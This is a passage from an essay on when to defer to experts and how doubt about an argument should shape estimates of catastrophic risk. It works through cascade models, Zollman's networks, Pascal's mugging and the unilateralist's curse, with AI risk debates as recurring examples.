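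Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution had shaped human brains for life on the savannah, and the same brains had planned a journey to the moon. But everyone in the conversation already knew about the moon landings, and it is easy to make a theory fit what you already know. Ngo was asking whether anyone had ever learned something new from the theory, and he thought Yudkowsky was relying on it more than the evidence justified.

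Yudkowsky attributed this demand to modest epistemology. He suspected that people like Ngo didn't trust their own understanding and wanted a public sign of success that even someone who hadn't grasped the theory could recognise. He doubted he could pass on his own understanding by argument. He thought Ngo would have to work through exercises that Yudkowsky didn't know how to set, such as finding dozens of ways to take money from people whose choices break the theory's rules.

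In earlier writing, Yudkowsky pointed out that probability theory does not distinguish between predicting a fact in advance and explaining it afterwards. Scientists insist on advance prediction because people cheat, often without noticing, by changing what they claim their theory predicts once they know the answer. He also noted that people in the nineteenth century rightly accepted natural selection mainly because it explained existing observations so well.

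A theory can deserve belief before it has predicted anything new, but recognizing this requires understanding the theory well enough to tell that it would have fitted different facts badly. A physicist who understands why energy is conserved can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the fault in it. Her neighbour, who doesn't understand this, can reasonably point to the long record of such machines failing. Ngo was spending hours on the theory itself and also asking for its record, which is ordinary scientific practice. He would have been modest in Yudkowsky's sense if he had refused to consider the theory until other people approved of it.

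Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed one of the mistakes that Garfinkel would list the following year. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on AI improving its own code and overlooked a more boring possibility, that researchers could get powerful AI sooner by using far more computing power. He thought his old argument was still right about self-improvement, but that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that such an argument depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else will happen first, and is wrong if that assumption is false. Yudkowsky accepted this, so he had publicly acknowledged at least one important error, although the lesson he drew was partly that AI could advance faster than people like Hanson expected.

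Ngo's point matters a great deal to outsiders. A theorist can learn something from an argument that is correct about the wrong subject, but that is little use to a donor who gave money because of its conclusion.

### Who has checked the argument?

An outsider might average the views of everyone who has studied a danger carefully, rather than rely on one person. Garfinkel considers this better than deferring to Yudkowsky, but warns that these people may overestimate the risk because of how they came to study it.

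Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument for a danger whose true probability is 5%. Nine hundred find it weak and put the probability at 1%, while the other hundred are impressed and put it at 41%. The average across all 1,000 is 5%, which is correct. But if only the hundred go on to work in the field, the average estimate in a survey of its experts will be 41%. They can all be honest and intelligent, and they may have joined only because they found the argument convincing.

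Selection also affects how well people test an argument. When someone inside the group finds a gap, the others try to repair it. People who think the repairs have failed tend to leave, and those who stay may think the surviving version is very strong. Suppose a sympathetic reader has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw in a long argument, and a hostile specialist has a 50% chance. If the readers work independently, ten sympathetic ones will all miss the flaw about 60% of the time, while two hostile specialists will both miss it only 25% of the time. Longer arguments are riskier because each step could contain a flaw. Even if each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

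None of this shows that a particular argument is wrong. A danger may also arise in several independent ways, so refuting one argument for it does not refute the others. Sceptics are a selected group too, since people who find an argument silly rarely spend years studying it. When someone changes sides after publicly committing to a view, as Karnofsky did, that is more informative than the agreement of someone who was convinced from the start, but we should also count people who changed their minds in the other direction.

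### Checks a donor can make

Suppose a donor who knows no virology is considering funding the six pandemic researchers. She can begin with their financial accounts. After Karnofsky's critique, a reader of *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* mentioned the theft to a friend who was studying accounting. The friend immediately asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's statements. They found no sign of an audit, and the friend said he would never give money to an organisation without one. This check took very little time and required no knowledge of AI. An audit can show whether the researchers look after money properly, but not whether the pandemic they describe is likely.

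The donor can then ask what the group will produce in the next year, and compare what it promised last year with what it delivered. If it promised a paper on laboratory accidents and produced a podcast instead, that is some evidence that it is unreliable. A group that can't name any result it expects may still be doing good work, but she won't be able to tell if it isn't.

An outsider can test the argument by asking a critic for the best objection, sending it to the researchers and showing their written answer to the critic. The exchange will show whether the researchers understand the objection and whether they concede anything, but the outsider may mistake the better writer for the person who is right. Karnofsky invited a similar exchange when he promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies if the institute officially approved them. That condition gave the institute a reason to choose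 its best material.

A donor considering a large gift should pay a few specialists, including some who doubt the conclusion, to check the step that seems weakest. This comes closest to judging the argument itself. She should ask each specialist only about claims within their own field.

If famous scientists endorse the group, an outsider can ask which of its claims they support and whether they have read the argument. If hardly any do, she should find out whether they considered the argument and rejected it or never looked at it. Karnofsky made the mistake of not checking this. By talking to a few people who left the field, she will learn of objections that the remaining members no longer hear.

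The outsider can also ask the researchers and their critics to forecast the same ten outcomes over the next two years, such as the number of reported laboratory accidents. This avoids disputes over which old predictions to count. The results will show her who is overconfident about the near future, but she can't learn much from them about a catastrophe that may be decades away.

Few people will do all this for a gift of $100. Most will sensibly copy a large funder that has done it, but they then rely on that funder's choice of reviewers. If fifty donors support a group because Open Philanthropy does, their support adds almost no evidence beyond Open Philanthropy's own grant.

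## Does a research field suffer when its members defer?

Researchers who defer to each other may each be making a sensible choice, as may donors who copy one large funder. But a research field's job is to find things out, and it can't do that if everyone defers without studying the problem. Lewis accepts that modesty could be "parasitic on a community level" in this way.

### A hundred guesses at the weight of a cow

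One reader of Lewis's essay proposed a model that makes it possible to measure the damage. People guess a cow's weight one after another. Each makes an observation of her own, which is correct on average but has a typical error of 1 unit, and also hears the average of all the earlier guesses. She then announces:

guess = D × (average of earlier guesses) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

D is the degree of deference, and it is the same for everyone except the first person, who has nobody to defer to. If the errors in the observations are independent, these are the typical errors after 100 guesses:

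| D | Error of the crowd's average | Error of the 100th person's guess | First person's share of the crowd's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 66% |

When D is 0.75, the rule reduces the 100th person's error from 1 to 0.37, but it makes the crowd's error more than three times what it would be if nobody deferred. The 100 people together are only about as accurate as eight independent guessers, and it would take about 17,000 people following the rule to match 100 independent ones. The crowd does worse because the first guess is part of the second, both are part of the third, and so on, until the first person's observation makes up about a third of the final average.

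One person can't fix this by deferring less. Suppose the other 99 people announce their own observations. The last person's error is 1 if she does the same but only 0.10 if she copies their average, and copying raises the crowd's error only from 0.1000 to 0.1005. Deferring helps her a lot and hardly hurts anyone else. But the same is true for everyone, and if they all copy, the crowd never learns more than the first person knew.

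Deference also makes the error harder to detect. With D at 0.75, most guesses fall close together, so an observer who assumed they were independent would estimate the error of the average at about 0.03, less than a tenth of the actual error. A survey of experts who have been listening to each other could mislead in the same way.

The model makes deference look worse than it often is, because it assumes that observations take no time or effort. Scientists could not make progress if they had to repeat every experiment in their field before relying on it, and a researcher who trusts her colleagues on nine questions has more time for the tenth. The crowd also eventually gets closer to the truth, as long as people don't defer completely.

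Lewis describes the same problem on a smaller scale by adding a third person, Charlie, to the disagreement about the oak. Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam, who stays at 0.8. Charlie's own impression is 0.4, and he averages it with the two credences he hears to reach 0.6. The average of the three original impressions is 0.53. Charlie has given Adam half the weight without realising it, because Beatrice's 0.6 was already an average of her impression and Adam's.

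### When everyone copies the first two people

Deference can do more harm when people see only what others chose and not how confident they were. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a long line of perfectly rational people could all make the same mistake, even though their combined evidence was enough to avoid it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens, using an example with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol.

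Suppose that Ann, Bob, Carol and others are deciding in turn whether to join a new research programme. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Ann follows hers. If Bob's evidence agrees with Ann's choice, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both join. Carol knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she should join even if her own evidence is against it. The next person therefore learns nothing about her evidence from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which a thousand people may join because of what the first two knew.

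With evidence of this quality, a person acting alone would be right 70% of the time, the crowd about 75%, and three people who shared their evidence and followed the majority 78%. Thousands of people who see each other's choices but not each other's evidence therefore do worse than three who share their evidence.

A slightly better expert can make a crowd less accurate. If Ann's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it, Bob and everyone else will always copy her, which reduces the crowd's accuracy to 71%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old precaution against this. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not follow senior ones.

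Cascades are fragile because everyone involved knows the cascade rests on little evidence, so a small public discovery can end it. They also don't usually form when people can give finely graded answers, since each answer then depends at least slightly on private evidence. So a field whose members publish probabilities and arguments is in less danger than one whose members see only who took which job. But a student choosing a research topic or a funder deciding on a grant often has to make a yes-or-no choice, and other people notice the choice more easily than the reasons for it.

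Overconfident people can help the crowd. If Bob slightly overrates his own evidence, he will follow it when it conflicts with Ann's choice, instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him can then infer his evidence from his choice. This change alone raises the crowd's eventual accuracy from 75% to about 81%, and Bob is still right 70% of the time. Carol would also give later people her evidence if she ignored the others' choices, but her own accuracy would fall from about 74% to 70%.

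Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, use this trade-off to explain why overconfidence survives. Their "entrepreneurs" ignore the herd and so reveal what they know, but they also make more mistakes and die more often. A group does best with some entrepreneurs but not too many, and the right number depends on the size of the group, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how good people's private information is.

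This is a reason to be glad that a field has some stubborn members, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are reasonable. Bob could have helped just as much by following his own evidence while knowing that it was no better than Ann's. The entrepreneurs in the model also suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, which may not be true of someone who acts alone on a private judgment about a dangerous technology.

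### Who should work on the less likely idea?

A field also has to divide its members among different approaches. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a good division of cognitive labour may require some scientists to work on theories that everyone, including them, considers less promising.

Suppose ten scientists are looking for a vaccine and all agree that approach A is better than approach B. If all ten work on A, they have a 60% chance of success. If two of them switch to B, the chance that A succeeds falls only to 57%, because the last two people on a team of ten add little, while B has a 20% chance of succeeding. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can produce this division of labor. A scientist who wants the credit for a discovery may choose B because she will have fewer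 rivals, even if she still thinks A is more likely to work.

The field may never learn that it was wrong about B if nobody works on it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2009) used the history of peptic ulcers as an example. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria might cause ulcers, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any in the stomach, and most researchers turned to stomach acid instead. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

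In Zollman's models, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives many patients the treatment she thinks is better, then looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. The doctors learn about the new treatment only if someone uses it. If it is better but its results happen to be poor for a while, and everyone sees them, all the doctors may abandon it and never learn that it is better. Zollman found that doctors who saw only their own results and those of two neighbours took longer to agree than doctors who saw everyone's, but were more likely to choose the better treatment. The group needed "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test both options and then ends.

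Stubborn doctors could also provide this diversity. But Zollman warned, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that stubbornness and limited communication together make disagreement last too long and are worse than either alone.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with different numbers. Zollman had assumed that the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time. In groups of ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, raising this to 51% reduced the advantage of limited communication to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in which each doctor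 saw only two neighbours' results always chose correctly, but they took 1,977 rounds.

Limited communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and theories that are difficult to tell apart. Much research on existential risk seems to fit this description, although Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models. They also find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it, and think it would be better for some people to keep testing both options, or for everyone to require more evidence before dropping one. The need for transient diversity itself held up in all the models they discussed.

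The doctors in Zollman's models share their results but not their opinions, so the models don't directly test deference. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues added a step in which scientists also tell each other their credences and move them closer together. This made groups less successful when each scientist tested the hypothesis she thought most likely to succeed, but did no harm when the scientists were more willing to explore.

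Justin and colleagues were responding to an earlier simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven, in which groups whose members compromised got closer to the truth than stubborn groups but took longer. They argue that such work tends to confuse what scientists believe with what they investigate. If they are right, deference hurts a field mainly when people who adopt the majority's opinion also adopt its research topics. Marshall and Warren could in principle have accepted that bacteria were an unlikely cause of ulcers and kept looking for them.

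In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks gave the name "independence thesis" to the general claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. They proved it for a formal model of scientific inquiry. If it also holds for real scientists, Lewis could be right about what each person should believe, and a field whose members all followed his advice could still do badly.

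### Keeping two credences

Lewis's solution is for people to report their own impressions and keep their all-things-considered views for decisions. If Beatrice tells Charlie 0.4, he can average three original impressions and get 0.53. The cow guessers could do the same by announcing their observations. The crowd's error would fall to 0.10, and anyone who adopted its average would have the same error. A reader of Lewis's essay traced the idea to an older list of discussion norms, which included separating "individual impressions" from "beliefs".

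Skipper, in *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, tests this remedy on an imaginary quiz show. Each team has 99 members who vote on yes-or-no questions after seeing their captain's answer. The captain is right 80% of the time and the others 60%. On a humble team, everyone sensibly trusts the captain and votes as he does, so the team is right 80% of the time. On a stubborn team, everyone ignores the captain, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. But a humble team can do as well if its members believe the captain and still vote for the answer they would have given without hearing him.

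This works only when the crowd knows enough. If the captain is right 90% of the time and the others only 55%, the stubborn team is right about 86% of the time and would do better to copy him. It also matters how many people hear the same adviser. Skipper imagines 100 voters, each right 55% of the time, split into pairs. Each pair has its own adviser, who is right 90% of the time. If the voters ignore their advisers, the majority is right 82% of the time. If they repeat their advisers' opinions, it is right 99.9% of the time, because there are still fifty independent opinions. Skipper concludes that people should ignore someone else's opinion when they vote only if the group would lose more from the lack of independence than it would gain from better votes. A specialist may therefore improve a field's judgment if two researchers consult them, but make it worse if everybody reads them.

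In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust uses a jury to explain why someone might reasonably keep using a method she knows is not the best available. Each of 99 jurors is right 90% of the time, and if their errors are independent, the majority is almost certain to be right. A juror called Nicolas knows this, so he trusts the jury's verdict more than his own. But the verdict is reliable only because the jurors each judge the case in their own way. It would take Nicolas more than eight hours to work out what his 98 colleagues would conclude, at five minutes each, so it makes more sense for him to reach his own conclusion, vote for it and then accept the verdict.

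Nicolas can wait for a verdict, but researchers seldom get one from their field. A researcher who wants to know what her colleagues would think if they hadn't listened to each other may have to work it out herself, which is much easier if they have published their own impressions.

Daoust also discusses whether jurors could vote for conclusions they no longer believe. He accepts that defending a conclusion one doesn't believe is sometimes harmless, since everyone understands that a lawyer may defend a client she thinks is guilty. But he imagines twelve jurors who convict a man and then explain that none of them thought he was guilty. People would stop trusting such a jury. Researchers also risk losing trust if they publish impressions that differ from what they believe all things considered, unless they say which of the two they are reporting.

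People may also lack the motivation to follow this remedy. Lewis doubts that most people could spend their lives pursuing an unorthodox view they think is probably wrong, and suspects that people who do groundbreaking research may need to be overconfident. He suggests a division of labour in which eccentric, overconfident people look for new ideas and more sober people evaluate them. He regards the overconfidence as a drawback that the community should try to reduce, not celebrate.

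This difficulty is real but probably not decisive. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, and companies still find people to develop them. Those people have salaries and colleagues, and they know that a failed trial won't end their careers. A researcher working alone on an unpopular theory may have none of these advantages. Funders could help by paying for good work on ideas that will probably fail, so that she can pursue her theory without having to believe it is likely to be true.

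People may also find it hard to keep the two numbers apart. Someone who has spent five years in a field has read what her colleagues recommended and absorbed many of their assumptions, so her "own" impression is partly theirs. But the separation need not be perfect. In the cow model, the crowd's error would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11 if people who tried to report only their own observations unknowingly gave the crowd's average a weight of 0.25. The damage becomes serious at a weight of 0.5 or more. Even perfect separation would not remove the mistakes that people share because they learned from the same few teachers.

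### How much do AI safety researchers defer?

Evidence on how much AI safety researchers defer to one another is mostly anecdotal. Garfinkel, for example, worried about newcomers who adopted Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. A critic commenting on Lewis's 2017 essay wrote that extreme forms of modesty had been popular among effective altruists, but that even those who endorsed them still did useful work because they did not practise them. The reader who proposed the cow model thought the community should encourage people to make many more guesses of their own.

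The forecasting projects of 2022 and 2023 provide some indirect evidence. The specialists who worried about AI hardly moved toward the sceptics, but one of the questions that mattered most to them was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is consistent with a field whose members defer to each other and not to outsiders, though it doesn't prove that they do. Such deference would be bad for the field because its members would lose much of their independence from one another without gaining a check from people who make different mistakes.

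Surveys of experts usually collect a single probability from each person, so they can't show how much of each answer came from other people. A better survey would collect two probabilities from each researcher, one for her own impression and one for her all-things-considered view, and the names of the people who had influenced her most. If a hundred researchers gave similar answers but most of them named the same five people, the agreement would be much weaker evidence than it looked.

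## When should doubt about your argument stop you from acting?

A researcher can keep two credences but must choose one course of action, and she may have little confidence in the argument behind it. Simple arithmetic shows why even strong doubt about an argument for danger usually doesn't justify ignoring the danger, though people often assume it does.

Suppose a donor hears an argument that a new technology has a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe. She thinks the argument has only a 10% chance of being sound, and if it isn't sound she would put the risk at 0.1%. Her overall estimate should be:

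(0.1 × 50%) + (0.9 × 0.1%) = 5.09%

She is 90% sure the argument fails, but her estimate is still about fifty times what it would have been if she had never heard the argument. To get her estimate below 0.2%, she would have to give the argument less than about a 1 in 500 chance of being sound, and few people can be that sure about an argument they haven't refuted. One of multifoliaterose's critics reasoned the same way in 2010 about Yudkowsky's chances of success.

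### Tiny risks and fallible calculations

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this reasoning to scientific reports that are meant to reassure us. If physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, they have calculated the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. They have left out the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

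P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Refining their calculation to give one in a trillion would barely lower the total risk unless it also made a flaw less likely.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although they knew mistakes could kill. The designers of the American bomb tested as Castle Bravo in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7.

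Physicists have missed a flaw in a safety argument too. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, might create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance of this below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that physicists had been wrong to treat Earth's survival as straightforward evidence of safety, because anyone alive to check would find that Earth had survived, however dangerous such collisions are. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

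This episode supports only half of the argument, because experts missed a flaw in an important safety case, but the collider turned out to be no more dangerous once someone had fixed the flaw. Most flawed proofs of safety are probably about things that are safe anyway, so the chance of disaster given a flaw matters as much as the error rate and is much harder to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues assumed for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Running the machine would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15%. They thought nobody should claim such a low figure without an argument for it, but a physicist could reply that they had no argument for a higher one.

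"Probing the Improbable" mainly recommends more checking. It praises the Large Hadron Collider's safety report for giving three separate reasons why black holes would be harmless, so that each could still hold if the others failed. It also recommends having a "red team" of devil's advocates try to demonstrate the risk. The paper denies that its reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out.

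Doubt lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises very low ones. If someone has an argument that catastrophe is 99% likely, is 80% confident in that argument, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, their overall estimate should be about 80%.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten) names the mistake of reasoning that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. It responds to *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) by Tyler Cowen, who had written with Hanson about honest disagreement. Cowen argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", without radical technological change, and that AI is about to end this. Nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and he thinks nobody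 can foresee those of AI either. He calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. The chance that the aliens want to kill us wouldn't be 1% just because you could list a hundred things they might want. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and anyone can make the list longer. A base rate wouldn't settle the question about AI either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed humanity. But by Alexander's rough count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out every time.

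One participant in the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* wrote that radical uncertainty about the safety of AI would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. The mixture formula implies the same, because doubt about an argument moves you toward what you would believe without it. Alexander suggests that people totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. This can't be a general rule, since it would give 50% each to AI killing everyone, making everyone rich and changing very little, which adds up to 150%. He didn't use this rule for AI himself, and said that his 33% came from thinking about the question a lot.

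Cowen also makes a better point, which Alexander quotes but doesn't answer. Destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adapts, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. If he is right, a detailed argument for doom deserves less trust than it seems to. The donor might then give it a 2% chance of being sound instead of 10%. Her estimate would fall from 5% to about 1%, which is still eleven times her estimate without the argument.

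### Why a large estimate may deserve little weight

People can also abuse this kind of calculation. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues a story by Bostrom in which a stranger claims to have magical powers and offers the philosopher Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal gives the stranger even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the expected reward is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more, so a person who decides this way will give his money to whoever makes the biggest false promise.

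In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky describes donors he had met who reasoned similarly about extinction. They thought that charities working to prevent it must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Karnofsky didn't object to maximising it in principle, but he thought these donors were wrong to take rough estimates of it at face value.

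His simplest example is a website that ranks beers. It treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A perfect score from only three reviews is probably luck, and this method lowers it to 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the equivalent for charities. Suppose you know from experience that projects of a certain kind do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a new project does 100 units, with a typical error of 10. If both your prior and the error follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), you should weight each figure by one divided by its variance:

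(1/1² + 100/10²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/10²) = 2 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 2

The estimate of 100 gets only about 1% of the weight, so you should expect about 2 units. If its typical error were 1, you should expect about 50 units, and if it were 100, you should hardly move from your initial expectation of 1.

Extravagant claims tend to be imprecise. If your prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with a typical error that is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 adjusts to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so in Pascal's mugging, Pascal should become less willing to pay as the stranger promises more. Someone who instead assigns a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and a 0.01% chance that it is accurate seems very cautious, but the value she calculates grows without limit as the claim does.

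Karnofsky thought that Ord and colleagues had made a mistake of this kind. They had pointed out that even a reader who was 90% sure their argument was wrong should raise a one-in-a-billion risk to about one in ten million. Karnofsky objected that people choose discounts such as 90% without asking how rough the estimate is or how far it departs from experience.

### A discovery or a mistake?

In the comments at GiveWell, Ord replied that he also adjusted his estimates toward a prior, but that a normal prior was wrong for both the mugger and the risks in his paper. Yudkowsky raised a related problem in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. He noticed that the prior and the estimate in Karnofsky's charts hardly overlapped, so they could not both be right. The example above has the same problem. If both distributions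 were correct, you would almost never see an estimate of 100, because it is nearly ten standard deviations from what you expected. Yudkowsky thought that someone in this position should admit confusion instead of calculating a compromise.

The answer depends heavily on what you think has gone wrong. If you allow a 1% chance that the project belongs to a rare kind whose value varies much more, with a standard deviation of 100, an estimate of 100 is overwhelming evidence that it belongs to that kind. The adjusted value then jumps from 2 to about 99. But if you also allow a 1% chance that whoever made the estimate blundered, so that its typical error is 100 instead of 10, a blunder explains the estimate about as well as a project of the rare kind does, and the adjusted value is about 50.

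The main question is whether exceptional opportunities are more common than serious mistakes, and you can't get the answer from the formula. In his work on charities, Karnofsky found more unjustified optimism in an estimate the more closely he looked at it. He put more trust in conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, and he wanted more evidence when someone asked him to do more.

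The donor who arrived at 5% is not in Pascal's position, because exaggerating the danger in the argument could at most double her estimate. A probability can't exceed 100%, while Pascal's mugger can promise anything. But she still needs a reason for giving the argument a 10% chance of being right. If she chose 10% because a lower number felt arrogant, she should distrust the resulting estimate. If she has read the argument, asked critics about it and found no fatal flaw, she has some reason for the number.

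Ord and Karnofsky were also concerned with different decisions. Ord and colleagues wanted people to investigate a possible danger before dismissing it, while Karnofsky wanted good evidence that a charity would achieve something before he recommended it. The donor can therefore believe that the technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still refuse to fund a group whose plan for preventing it rests on a guess.

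Yudkowsky agreed with Karnofsky about very small probabilities. He said he had repeatedly told colleagues at the Singularity Institute to stop using them, and that people who couldn't argue for at least a medium chance of a large effect shouldn't bother. He thought the case for working on AI met this standard. When a reader asked what people should do if they thought the institute was unlikely to succeed, Yudkowsky said they should look for another approach with a medium chance. If they couldn't find one, they should fund whoever seemed most competent, because doing nothing was unacceptable. The reader shared this intuition but wanted a theoretical justification for it.

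### When the remedy could do harm

In these examples, someone who acts on a bad argument loses only money or time. Doubt matters more when the action is dangerous. Suppose the donor could fund a plan that would cut the risk from 50% to 25% if the argument is sound, but would create a new 1% risk of catastrophe if it isn't. If she thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, the plan removes 2.5 percentage points of risk on average and adds 0.9, so it is worth considering. If she thinks the chance is 3%, the plan removes 0.75 points and adds 0.97, so she should refuse. The added and removed risks are equal when the chance is just under 4%. Research that creates no new risk has no such threshold, so she only has to ask whether it is worth the cost.

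She has to judge whether she is above or below 4%, and other people who could carry out the same plan will judge differently. This creates a further danger, even if they are all sensible and well-meaning.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe what happens when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. One of their examples is the gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half. Suppose five laboratories could each release mosquitoes with a gene drive, and that a release would do more harm than good, with a value of −1. Each laboratory estimates this value honestly, but with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1.

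A laboratory will release the mosquitoes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of this is about 16%. The chance that at least one of five laboratories makes such an error is:

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

With twenty laboratories, the chance of release is about 97%, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The release goes ahead because the most optimistic laboratory decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high even when their average is accurate. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else there thought the item was worth less.

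Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one of them, Thomas Austin, to think it was a good idea. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues are less sure about the case of the *Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in the 1970s. Four governments were thought to know the secret, and each had decided to keep it.

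### How to avoid acting too often

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who want to serve the common good in such situations. Each should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. They may still disagree, as participants did in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

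The laboratories can also adjust their own estimates without talking to each other. A laboratory's decision to release the mosquitoes makes a difference only if all the others have decided against it, so each laboratory should estimate the value of a release as if it knew that they had. In one version of the model, with four agents, each should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 1, not just above zero. If the true value is −1, this cuts the chance that anyone acts from about 50% to about 9%. If the true value is +1, someone still acts about 94% of the time.

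Finally, people can keep their own beliefs but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." It may appeal to someone who rejects Lewis's advice about belief, because a laboratory can go on thinking that the other four are wrong and publish its reasons, as long as it doesn't release the mosquitoes. The group could follow the law, hold a vote or even let its tallest member decide. These are the chances that five agents would carry out a harmful act (with a value of −1) and a good one (+1) under different rules:

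| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | over 99% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone may block the act | under 1% | 42% |

Majority voting works very well here because the errors are independent. If people can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if they think the majority would approve. More practically, in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this until February 1975, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

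It isn't obvious who should vote. If only those who can carry out the act vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought it was a bad idea never learned how to do it. The act may also affect millions of people who can't carry it out. If one country intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others may reasonably refuse to count its vote.

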